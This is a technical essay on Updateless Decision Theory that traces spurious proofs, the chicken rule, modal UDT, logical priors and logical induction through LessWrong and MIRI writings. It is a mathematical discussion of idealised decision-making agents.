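Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, describes such an agent. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order, asks of each whether PA proves that the action yields it, and keeps the first one for which the answer is yes. Say that it starts with 5 for the $5 bill and with 0 for the $10 bill. Now suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5:

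1. PA then also proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.
2. So PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because the "if" clause is false.
3. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10. It records 5 for the $5.
4. The agent takes the $5.

PA can carry out this reasoning, as long as it can prove the order in which the agent asks its questions. So PA proves that if it proves "the agent takes the $5", then the agent takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. PA is sound, so the agent takes the $5.

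The proof that taking the $10 yields 0 is spurious. It contains no error, and its conclusion is true as a material conditional, but only because the proof leads the agent to leave the $10 bill alone.

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when agents of this kind choose wrongly. With two actions, and setting ties aside, the agent takes the worse one if the first utility it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's actual utility and the first utility it tries for the worse action. In the example, the first of these values is 0 and the other two are 5.

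Slepnev had published a more sinister case two years earlier, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), after Fallenstein pointed out the danger. His agent receives a proof from a separate program Q and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u while everything else yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do in some other way. The world program pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Let X be the statement

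$$(A=1\Rightarrow U=5)\ \wedge\ (A\neq 1\Rightarrow U\leq 5)$$

Q searches through all proofs and outputs the first proof of X it finds. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and the world program gives 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second because its "if" clause is false. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this implication from the code, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

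This agent checks everything it receives and accepts only valid proofs. Slepnev concluded that UDT can't rely on just any "mathematical intuition module" that gives valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead the agent to choose any action.

He also showed how it could happen without malice. Suppose the branch of the world program that pays 10 includes a long calculation. A proof that this branch is better has to go through the calculation, which makes the proof longer. The spurious proof can ignore that branch, so it stays about as short as before. It isn't obviously foolish for a designer to make the agent start with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs, but the agent may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice for the wrong reason.

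### The chicken rule

Nesov had found a remedy in April 2011. He put it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev used this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells you whether any given program will eventually stop. It can also tell you whether a statement has a proof, since you can ask whether a program that searches for one would stop. Both the agent and the world program can consult the oracle. Let T be the agent's theory, for example PA. The agent follows these steps:

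1. If T proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. For every action a, find a number u such that T proves "if A = a, then U = u". If there is no such number for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest number.

People call step 1 the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev then proved two lemmas about Newcomb's problem.

*Lemma 1.* T proves that A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000 and that A = 2 implies U = 1,000. The proof only requires substituting each action into the world program's code, as before.

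*Lemma 2.* If T is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose T also proved that A = 1 implies U = 42. U can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so T would prove A ≠ 1. By step 1, the agent would then return 1, so T would have proved something false. The same argument applies to A = 2.

The lemmas imply that the agent finds exactly one number for each action and takes one box. It never carries out the threat in step 1, because a sound theory never proves that the agent won't take an action that it then takes. T can't prove Lemma 2, since the proof assumes that T is sound.

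In the choice between $5 and $10, the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof at its first step, because the agent would take the $10 if PA proved that it doesn't. Benson-Tilsen found that his agents could get the same protection from their search order. If they try the highest possible utility first for every action, then a proof that they won't take some action leads to a proof that the action yields the maximum, so they take it. He showed that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

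An alternative is to give every action a small probability, so that none is impossible. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested imagining that each agent has a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev objected that the copies would have to randomise together. If the agent in front of the boxes acts at random but the copy inside the predictor doesn't, the prediction stays the same whichever boxes the agent takes, and taking both looks $1,000 better.

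In February 2012 another LessWrong contributor wrote the model out with all the proofs, replacing the programs with formulas of arithmetic. An agent is then a formula that refers to itself, and it needs no oracle because nobody runs it. If PA proves that the agent will choose one of two actions, C and D, it chooses the other. Otherwise, it chooses C if PA proves that C gives the higher payoff, and D if not. The agent takes the better of two simple payoffs and cooperates with itself in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. The contributor's proofs assume that PA stays consistent when we add the axiom that PA is consistent, which is weaker than assuming that PA is sound.

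### What the agent maximises

For an agent with the chicken rule, we can define the value of an action as

$$v_T(a)=\text{the number } u \text{ such that } T\vdash(A=a\Rightarrow U=u)$$

If every action has a value, these values form a proper objective, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Slepnev offered this as a notion of optimality relative to T, meaning that if T proves an action is best, the agent takes it. The world program is still constant, and nobody has marked where the agent's action enters it.

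Slepnev's outside evaluator, who already knows what the agent does, can use the objective too, because v_T depends on what T proves and not on what the evaluator knows. It is a mathematical fact that T proves a value of 1,000 for taking both boxes, and no other value, and this remains true after the agent has taken one box.

In a sense, the action not taken even happens somewhere. T doesn't prove A ≠ 2, so we can add A = 2 as an axiom without causing a contradiction. By another theorem of Gödel's, every consistent theory has a model, which is a mathematical structure where all its axioms hold. So in some structure, all the axioms of T hold and the agent takes both boxes. This structure isn't the ordinary whole numbers, where the agent takes only one box, but everything T proves is true in both.

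To get this objective, we have added a list of actions and a theory to the fixed program, along with a condition on the agent's code. The condition rules out many agents, including the one-line program that returns "one box". PA immediately proves that this program doesn't take both boxes, so every number qualifies as the value of taking both. The objective also depends on the theory. If we strengthen T with the axiom that T is sound, the stronger theory can prove both lemmas and deduce that the agent takes one box, so taking both boxes no longer has a definite value. An agent that reasons in the stronger theory needs a chicken rule for that theory.

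In some worlds the objective doesn't exist. Suppose action 1 is rewarded if T is consistent and action 2 is rewarded if it isn't. T can't prove the utility of either action, so the agent gives up at step 2. A reader suggested assigning 0 to actions without a provable utility. Slepnev agreed that the algorithm would then run, but he was uncomfortable calling it optimal, because such worlds often arise from games in which the players have different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those games. He thought that the theory dealt well enough with problems where short proofs of the right conditionals exist, but that it had no good account of even slightly harder problems, such as "agent simulates predictor", where the agent can work out what its predictor did.

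Nesov was at first enthusiastic about the chicken rule as a way to construct counterfactual worlds, but soon found it less interesting. We could get the same effect by replacing the agent with an equivalent one whose action can't be proved in T. However, we would first have to find every instance of the agent in the world program, which is most of what we wanted the decision theory to do. He then wondered whether the agent could make its own action unprovable in T, so that nobody would have to replace it. The chicken rule does roughly this, but only for an agent that has the rule in its code.

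Critics of the chicken rule weren't satisfied either. *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe"* appeared on LessWrong in March 2013. The following year, Benson-Tilsen complained that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he thought it unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number only when it is about to choose it, so a brain scan can show that it is about to choose 5. If the agent treats the scan as a proof, the rule makes it choose 10 and the scan turns out to be wrong. If it doesn't, the rule gives it no guidance about what to do with strong evidence of its own choice.

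### Agents in provability logic

Slepnev also devised a version of UDT that doesn't need an oracle. It uses provability logic, a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). Its formulas combine simple statements with "and", "or", "not" and □. Because the language is restricted in this way, a computer can work out what agents written in it will do. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this for pairs of agents playing against each other.

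This version, modal UDT, has finitely many actions and a finite list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks whether PA proves that any action leads to it, and takes the first action for which there is a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. Starting from the best outcome has the same effect here as in Benson-Tilsen's agents, although modal UDT has no separate chicken rule.

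Modal UDT can fail because PA is too weak. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example with a simplified agent. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Suppose, reasoning inside PA, that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

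So PA proves that action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and we would naturally say that action 1 would have yielded 10. The proof doesn't rely on the statement "the agent doesn't take action 1", which PA can't prove. The example is a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that the length of proofs might separate real consequences from spurious ones. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had proposed similar tests, such as checking whether the quickest way to prove a conditional is to refute its "if" clause. Slepnev replied that he could defeat these tests by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

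We can cure the agent in this example by letting it use the true axiom "PA is consistent". It then proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. Fallenstein proved in 2014 that something similar works for a whole class of problems. (The links under *A primer on provability logic* date the result to 15 November.) Fallenstein had previously proved a version for proofs of limited length with Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares. The theorem for modal UDT has these conditions:

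- There are finitely many actions and finitely many ranked outcomes.
- For each outcome j, a formula Pⱼ of provability logic specifies when it occurs, with the agent's actions as variables. The logic proves that exactly one outcome occurs.
- The logic proves that the problem is fair, in the sense that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. If a and b stand for the actions of two agents, it proves

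$$(a\leftrightarrow b)\rightarrow\big(P(a)\leftrightarrow P(b)\big)$$

For every such problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

Fallenstein's proof takes φ to be a complete list of what each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome. It can't act on a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, because its axioms are all true and it would then get an outcome better than any available. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that φ doesn't have to be tailored so closely to the problem. Let PA+1 be PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 add the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For every problem that meets the conditions, some theory in this series is strong enough.

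The theorem's standard of success is what the best agent we could put in the problem's open slot would get. If its theory is strong enough, modal UDT meets this standard by proof search, without knowing where it is in the world program. But someone has to choose the theory, and no single theory is strong enough for every problem.

### Evil problems

A LessWrong contributor called drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein formalised the argument for agents in provability logic. The "evil" problem for a particular theory gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does what the theory would do on that same problem, and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. The targeted theory always gets the second-best outcome, even though a trivial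 program that always takes a different action gets the best.

This is compatible with the optimality theorem, in which φ can differ from problem to problem. Modal UDT with a stronger theory is a different agent from modal UDT with PA, so it can do well on the PA version's evil problem, but it has an evil problem of its own.

It isn't clear how much this counts against the theory. One commenter thought the evil problem merely sets a calculation that is slightly too hard for the targeted agent, while giving its rival longer to think. If the agent were told what its rival would choose, it could do just as well. Fallenstein also pointed out that the result depends on whether we compare agents or actions. Another agent would have done better, but the targeted agent wouldn't have done better by acting differently, since the problem would have punished whatever it chose.

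### Unique but wrong

Fallenstein found a more worrying case for the chicken rule, in which the agent seems to choose badly even though everything works as intended. The agent can take either a bill that is always worth $5 or a second bill that is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. A program that simply takes the second bill gets $10, but modal UDT takes the $5.

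The reason is another application of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes the second bill, it gets nothing". The agent works down from the best outcome and stops searching, at the latest, when it finds the proof that the first bill yields $5. So it takes the second bill only if it has found a proof that the bill yields $10 or $5. Combined with the supposed theorem, that would prove that the agent doesn't take the second bill, and the bill would be worth nothing. So if PA proves that taking the second bill yields nothing, then taking it does yield nothing. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that taking the second bill yields nothing.

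Here each action has exactly one provable payoff, 5 or 0, and the agent picks the higher, which is correct by its own objective. The trouble lies in the models that supply the alternatives. PA has models in which the agent takes the second bill, but in all of them it does so only because, according to that model, PA proves that it won't. In reality the agent never carries out its threat to act against such a proof, but the payoff in this problem depends on whether the threat is in force.

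The optimality theorem probably doesn't apply, because the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. A stronger theory would help here, but Fallenstein noted that we could then design a similar problem for that theory. Slepnev's objective therefore provides something to optimise, but its values aren't always the ones we would want an agent to maximise.

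### Doing without the oracle

In 2023 another LessWrong contributor independently rediscovered the chicken rule, in a form that an ordinary computer could run in principle. The agent has a finite list of actions, and PA must prove some particular utility for each one. For each action in turn, the agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds one showing either that the action yields some utility or that the agent won't take the action. In the first case, it records the utility and moves on to the next action. In the second, it takes the action immediately. Once it has a utility for every action, it picks the action with the highest.

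With this design, a proof that the agent won't take an action can't be shorter than the shortest proof of what the action yields. If there were a shorter one, the agent would find it first and take the action. PA could check that finite run, so PA would prove both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't. The argument needs only the consistency of PA, whereas Slepnev's Lemma 2 needs soundness, because PA can't check what an oracle does.

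The agent therefore can't derive a number for an action by first proving that it won't take that action. The proposal's author didn't claim to be certain that this solved the problem, since "spurious counterfactual" is a vague concept. The worthless second bill supports that caution, because PA proves the bill worthless without proving that the agent won't take it. Nesov told the author that the idea already existed as the chicken rule.

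### A prior over all programs

So far the agent has had one known world program, but UDT allows a prior over all of them. With infinitely many programs, the agent can't usually prove its exact expected utility. Instead it can look for proofs that an action yields *at least* some amount:

$$T\vdash\Big(A=a\ \Rightarrow\ \sum_i w_i\,u_i(E_i)\geq L\Big)$$

The agent spends a limited time searching for proofs, then takes the action with the highest lower bound L. As before, it doesn't need to know where it is in any of the programs.

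This works best if utility has a known minimum. Suppose every uᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The programs after the first ten have a total weight of 1/1,024, so if the agent can prove what an action yields in the first ten, its lower bound is less than a thousandth below the true value. If utilities could be arbitrarily negative, an unexamined program might outweigh all the examined ones, however small its weight, and the agent might have no useful lower bound.

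But the action with the highest proven bound may not be the best one. Suppose one action yields 0.6 in every program, and the agent can prove this for all of them. Another action yields 1 in every program, but the agent has so far proved this only for the first. The proven bounds are 0.6 and 0.5, so the agent takes the worse action. Proving one more case for the better action would raise its bound to 0.75, and the agent would choose correctly. So the decision can depend on when the search stops, which is the kind of arbitrary limit that Slepnev wanted to remove from his first algorithm. A longer search doesn't always help, because T can't settle the utility of some programs, and the agent has to count each of those at its minimum, however likely a better result may seem.

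## Assigning probabilities to logical consequences

An agent that relies on proofs has to count every unproved payoff as the lowest possible one. Dai's agent could assign probabilities to unproved payoffs instead, because the mathematical intuition M was meant to supply reasonable beliefs about unfinished calculations. Slepnev left M out when he listed the fixed programs, the weights and the utilities. Restoring M gives the agent something to maximise, but only because M assigns some probability to histories that never happen.

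### Where the objective gets its variation

UDT1.1 scores each policy f by the sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all vectors of histories E. U doesn't depend on f, so if M(f, E) were the same for every f, all policies would have the same score.

Let f* be the agent's real policy, and let E* be the real histories. Suppose M is right about the real policy, so that M(f*, E*) = 1 and f* scores U(E*). If M also assigned probability 1 to E* under every other policy, they would all score U(E*), and we would be back to Slepnev's single number. A policy can therefore score differently from f* only if M assigns some probability under that policy to histories that do not occur.

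Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a copy of S, and suppose S returns "one box". These are the values of M that we would like the agent to use:

| History | Payoff | M for "one box" | M for "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, takes one | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| empty, takes one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| full, takes both | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| empty, takes both | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are 1,000,000 and 1,000, so the agent takes one box. The 1 in the last column belongs to a history that can't occur, because S doesn't return "two boxes".

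### An M that includes every mathematical truth

We might hope to find the right M by improving it until it reflects every mathematical truth. The usual way to get M from a probability distribution P is to condition on the policy:

$$M(f,E)=\frac{P(f\text{ and }E)}{P(f)}$$

If the probabilities take all of mathematics into account, P("one box") is 1 and P("two boxes") is 0. The formula then gives correct entries in the "one box" column but 0/0 for every entry in the "two boxes" column.

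Many ways of filling the empty column are consistent with the truth. Let w be the weight on the full box if S takes both. Taking both then scores 1,000 + 1,000,000w, which is less than 1,000,000 if w is below 0.999. For any such w, the agent takes one box, and M is right about everything that happens. But an agent whose M makes one-boxing look worthless takes both boxes, and its M is also right about everything that happens, so complete mathematical knowledge is compatible with either choice.

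The problem arises even if M is far from omniscient. Mathematicians call an assignment of probabilities to statements coherent if it gives logical truths probability 1, gives equivalent statements the same probability, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). If a coherent assignment also gives the axioms of PA probability 1, then by a theorem P(φ) must be the chance that φ holds in a randomly chosen model of PA. When S halts, PA proves what it returns, so S returns the same output in every model. A coherent M that gives the axioms probability 1 therefore gives every other output probability 0, even if nobody has done the calculation. A commenter on Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) made the same point about π, arguing that you can't consistently be certain of the axioms and give the millionth digit a 50 per cent chance of being odd. To leave the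 agent a choice, M must violate at least one of these conditions.

Someone replying to McAllister in 2010, apparently Nesov, read M differently, as the probability that the conditional "if the agent has policy f, the history is E" is true. If the conditional is material, its probability is

$$P(f\rightarrow E)=1-P(f)+P(f\text{ and }E)$$

This probability is defined even when P(f) is zero, but it is then 1 for every history, so the undefined column in the table above becomes a column of 1s. Over n possible histories the probabilities add up to n − (n − 1)P(f), which is 4 for two-boxing, whereas McAllister requires them to add up to 1.

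### Part of the problem or part of the solution

Slepnev may have left M out because he didn't consider it part of what the agent is given. In one LessWrong exchange, someone argued that M belongs to the solution, and that the problem consists of the programs and a utility function over their histories, with any prior built into the utilities. On this view, we should be able to infer M from the programs and the utility function, as we already can in simple cases.

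The other participant answered that M adds nothing to the axioms when the agent can do nearly all the relevant mathematics. When the agent can't, it has to average its utilities using M's probabilities, which then play the role of a prior.

Either classification has a drawback. If M is part of the problem, then two agents with the same programs, weights and utilities but different Ms face different problems, and we can't say that one of them has M wrong. This was Nesov's complaint about McAllister's M for the two copies, though McAllister said he was only proving that a successful UDT1 agent exists.

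If M is part of the solution, we need a standard for whether M is correct. We can check M's treatment of the real policy against the real histories, but as Newcomb's problem shows, those histories put almost no constraint on how M treats the other policies. Slepnev's question then becomes where the standard comes from.

### Worlds that no short proof rules out

Fallenstein gave M a definite form in 2012. A logical world labels every sentence of arithmetic up to some enormous length true or false, in any combination, so most worlds are full of contradictions. The construction discards every world refuted by a theorem on an even more enormous list of PA's theorems, and gives each remaining world the same probability. This is like tossing a coin for every sentence, and tossing them all again if the results contain a short contradiction. The agent calculates the expected utility of a policy by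 averaging over the worlds in which it has that policy. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* later used the same formalism for another version of UDT.

A version with only two sentences, "S returns 'one box'" and "the predictor returns 'one box'", works for Newcomb's problem. Flipping a fair coin to decide whether each sentence is true gives four equally likely worlds. A short proof that the predictor runs a copy of S eliminates the two worlds where they disagree, leaving two with a probability of one half each. In one, S takes one box and gets 1,000,000, and in the other, S takes both and gets 1,000. The agent matches each action to the right payoff because the list of theorems includes the link between S and the predictor but not the output of S.

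A longer list would eventually include that output too, leaving only one world, so the other policy's value would be undefined. Fallenstein prevented this with a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes the agent immediately adopt any policy with probability zero. Since PA is sound, the agent never has to do so, so all the conditional probabilities are defined. The agent also always halts.

When a reader asked whether the probabilities converge as the list of theorems grows, Fallenstein replied that they do, but that only one policy has positive probability in the limit, because what the agent does can be proved in PA by simulating it. The other policies remain possible only relative to a list too short to include the agent's decision. Fallenstein had chosen equal probabilities for lack of a better idea, mainly to have a concrete prior to prove things about. Another reader thought this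 left the hard part unsolved, namely reconciling short proofs that give probabilities with long proofs that give certainties.

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski proposed a prior over logical theories and explained why the Solomonoff prior is unsuitable. We can encode sentences as bit strings and update the Solomonoff prior on the ones we accept, but it treats them only as bits. It therefore ignores the logical consequences of the accepted sentences and leaves some probability on the negations of sentences we have already accepted.

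### Weighting consequences by their proofs

In September 2013, Slepnev and Paul Christiano tried to construct M at a workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes two failed attempts and one that partly succeeded.

The first attempt was to build theories at random, adding one axiom at a time and checking only for short contradictions. This can get stuck, because adding an axiom and adding its negation may both produce a short contradiction. The second attempt was to score complete theories by how many consistency checks they passed. A counterfactually implied B if some theory containing both scored as well as the best theory containing A. But PA is consistent with the statement that PA is consistent, and also with its negation. A theory containing PA and either statement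 can therefore get a perfect score, so PA counterfactually implies both.

The third attempt generated proofs in PA at random, with shorter ones more likely, and discarded the invalid ones. It defined the probability that action a yields u as the chance that a random proof of a statement of the form "if A = a, then U = v" has v = u. For each action, these probabilities add up to 1, and the action the agent actually takes gets its actual payoff with certainty.

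Suppose S takes one box, and there are only two proofs about taking both. One substitutes "two boxes" into the world program and shows in 20 lines that it yields 1,000. The other is spurious. It simulates S, finds that S doesn't take both boxes, and concludes in 30 lines that taking both yields 1,001,000. If a proof of n lines has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the 20-line proof has 1,024 times the weight of the other, so taking both boxes scores

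$$1{,}000+\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}025}\approx 1{,}976$$

The spurious proof still counts, but far too little to affect the choice. This method gives M definite values for actions the agent doesn't take, and it needs no chicken rule. But it relies on the sensible proofs being shorter than the spurious ones, and Slepnev had shown the year before that a long calculation in the right branch of the world program can make the spurious ones shorter.

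### Logical induction and actions never taken

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a more general method called logical induction. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* describes it as a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader who can work out trades reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices never came to reflect a pattern that a quick calculation could reveal, a trader could profit from it forever. The prices therefore come to reflect such patterns, often long before anyone proves the statements involved. For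 example, if no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents for digits that the algorithm hasn't yet calculated. In the limit, the prices are coherent and a share in any theorem costs $1.

The guarantee concerns the long run, so the prices at any particular time can be badly wrong. Still, logical induction seems to provide what Dai wanted from M. Before anyone has worked out what S returns, both outputs can have positive prices, and the agent can estimate the value of each by conditioning on it.

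These estimates are unreliable for actions that the agent almost never takes. A bet on what would follow from an action is called off if the agent does something else, so a trader with absurd opinions about an action can lose money on them only if the agent takes it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its early prices imply that the $10 bill is worthless. It takes the $5 every time, so the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls towards zero. The estimated value of the $10 bill is then a ratio of two tiny prices that no trader has much reason to correct.

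Small errors in such prices can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that it will take one box and get $1,000,000. Suppose also that the prices imply a one in ten billion chance that S and the predictor both return "two boxes", and a one in a million chance that S returns "two boxes" while the predictor returns "one box", perhaps because of a remaining doubt about the predictor's code. The second chance is 10,000 times the first, so conditional on taking both boxes, the opaque box is almost certainly full and the expected payoff is about $1,000,900. This is more than $1,000,000, so the agent should take both boxes.

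Random exploration is the usual remedy. The agent takes a random action with some small probability, so every action keeps a positive probability and the bets on its consequences are sometimes settled. If the agent with the two bills chooses at random 1 per cent of the time, it soon learns what the $10 bill is worth. This costs 2.5 cents per decision on average, because half of the random choices take the $5 bill. But if one of the two actions destroys something worth $1,000,000, the same exploration costs $5,000 per decision on average, and if an action kills the agent, it can't learn by repeating it.

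Exploration can also mislead the agent. Slepnev had pointed out that taking both boxes looks $1,000 better if the agent randomises and the predictor's copy doesn't. Over repeated trials, this mistake sustains itself. Suppose the agent normally takes one box, and the predictor foresees its normal choice but not its random ones. When the agent randomly takes both, it finds $1,001,000, so it learns to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. A random one-box choice now earns nothing and taking both earns $1,000, so the agent never goes back. All its averages are accurate, but they measure what happens when it departs from its policy, whereas the predictor responds to the policy.

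A single decision gives an agent nothing to learn from. One commenter who favoured learning-based theories accepted that any behaviour is reasonable in a true one-off decision, because the agent hasn't yet learned how to reason. But the agent may have learned enough from other problems to recognise the one it faces.

### Agent simulates predictor

M's values also depend on how much the agent computes before it reads them off. cousin_it included a problem in a list from November 2010 in which computing more does harm even though the agent hasn't yet found its own output. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent plays Newcomb's game and has far more computing power than Omega. Omega can't run the agent, but it can reason about it:

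1. The agent simulates Omega and learns what it predicted.
2. If Omega predicted one box, the opaque box is full. Taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If Omega predicted two boxes, the opaque box is empty. Taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
4. So the agent takes both boxes, whatever it finds in step 1.
5. Omega works through steps 1 to 4 in general terms, predicts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

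After the agent simulates Omega, M gives weight only to histories in which the box is empty, whichever policy it evaluates. This is correct about the box, but it removes the link between choice and prediction that made one-boxing worthwhile, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't simulate Omega might have seen that link and taken $1,000,000.

Nesov thought there was nothing to explain, because the predictor doesn't depend on the agent's decision. He compared it to a rock that happens to have "two boxes" written on it, and thought the agent was right to take both. Gary Drescher replied that the predictor doesn't depend on the decision in UDT's sense of dependence, but that the problem raises the question of whether this is the right sense. Thirteen years later, Dai answered Nesov that the predictor isn't like a rock, because it reaches its prediction by reasoning about how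 a UDT1.1 agent would treat the result of a simulation. Dai's argument is stronger. If the designer had installed an agent that reliably ignored the simulation, and Omega could have worked that out, the opaque box would have been full, whereas the writing on a rock would be the same for any agent.

Under the list, a commenter called ata suggested that the agent should choose not to simulate Omega. Slepnev replied that he wanted a general theory that would solve this case automatically, rather than a solution to this case alone, and that existing versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". Nesov later preferred a version of the problem in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and, if it does, whether to use the result.

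A version with formal proofs fails less visibly. According to *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent's theory proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the theory had proved both conditionals, or neither, we could see that something had failed, but it proves only the one we don't want. One could still defend taking both boxes here, since the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent.

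Slepnev's list included a bargaining version too. Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, neither player gets anything. Otherwise, each gets what they wrote. Two superintelligences could presumably settle on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that it will predict this and settle for $1.

### Choosing before doing the mathematics

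These cases suggest that the agent should treat the result of its simulation the way UDT treats an observation. It would choose a policy before running the simulation, using an M that includes how Omega reasons but not what Omega predicts, and stick to that policy afterwards. People call this being logically updateless.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev gave a general argument for updateless logical probabilities, based on a problem of Dai's. In this version of counterfactual mugging, the parity of the millionth digit of π takes the place of the coin, and Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and must decide only whether the successor pays when asked. If the AI gives each parity a probability of 0.5, a successor that pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so the AI writes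 one that pays. If the AI would itself refuse after calculating the digit, it disagrees with the successor it would have written. To avoid this, it seems to need weights on mathematical possibilities that it never revises. But once the successor has a proof that the digit is even, paying feels like handing over $100 because of a fact as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

The agent can't always ignore the digit, either. Consider an ordinary bet that pays $1 for naming the digit's parity correctly and costs $1 for naming it wrongly. An agent that sticks to its even odds expects to win nothing, whereas one that calculates the digit wins $1. So the agent should ignore the digit in one problem and use it in the other.

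Slepnev and Christiano's workshop proposal handles both. The agent assigns weights to several theories, some of them inconsistent, such as PA with the axiom that a certain digit is even and PA with the axiom that it is odd. It samples random proofs from all of them and uses the results to choose a program to run instead of choosing an output directly. It chooses a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly for the ordinary bet, and one that pays for counterfactual mugging. The algorithm, which Slepnev named UDT1.5, depends on a suitable prior over theories, which he didn't specify.

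*Open problem* describes what its author calls a thin logical prior, which would have to be computable and give reasonable beliefs about the consequences of each policy, yet contain only a fixed stock of logical facts. These requirements are in tension because reasonable beliefs about a predictor require a good deal of mathematics, which may also imply what the predictor will predict. In February 2016, *Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposed an alternative to the prior in UDT1.5, with a property meant to let the agent endorse improvements in its own logical knowledge.

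Another option is to run a logical inductor for a short, fixed time, use its prices to choose a successor program, and then run that program. This gives the right result for both the mugging and the ordinary bet if the inductor has already learned that the digit is hard to predict. But early prices may be terrible, which would make the choice of successor terrible too. With more time, the agent understands the problem better but also learns more of the facts it was supposed to ignore, and nobody has a rule for when to stop.

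The logical version of counterfactual mugging may not be well defined. Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to pay, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, and no correct calculation could verify that. A commenter on Slepnev's 2012 post suggested that Omega should go by whichever conditional about the agent has the shorter proof. Another asked why an agent should lose out merely because the digit has a very short proof. The conclusion of the exchange was that formulating the problem was about as hard as solving it. In this case, at least, M is part of the problem statement, because no one can state the agent's payoffs until Omega has an M of its own.

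Ignoring mathematical facts can do harm in games. If both players in the $10 game commit to writing $9 before working out what the other will do, they both get nothing. Each has a reason to commit early, before learning that the other has already done so. This is known as the commitment races problem. One commenter therefore proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but update on their computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that people actually face. It would do badly in a world with many logical muggings, but the commenter doubted that these were common and thought the agent could bind itself in advance when it expected one.

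### Dai's reassessment

Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023) that UDT had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but that he was no longer sure it was on the right track. His list of open problems includes how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions, and how to make logical updatelessness work. He added that UDT agents can reason about correlations with other agents because they have their own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, and that people have neither.

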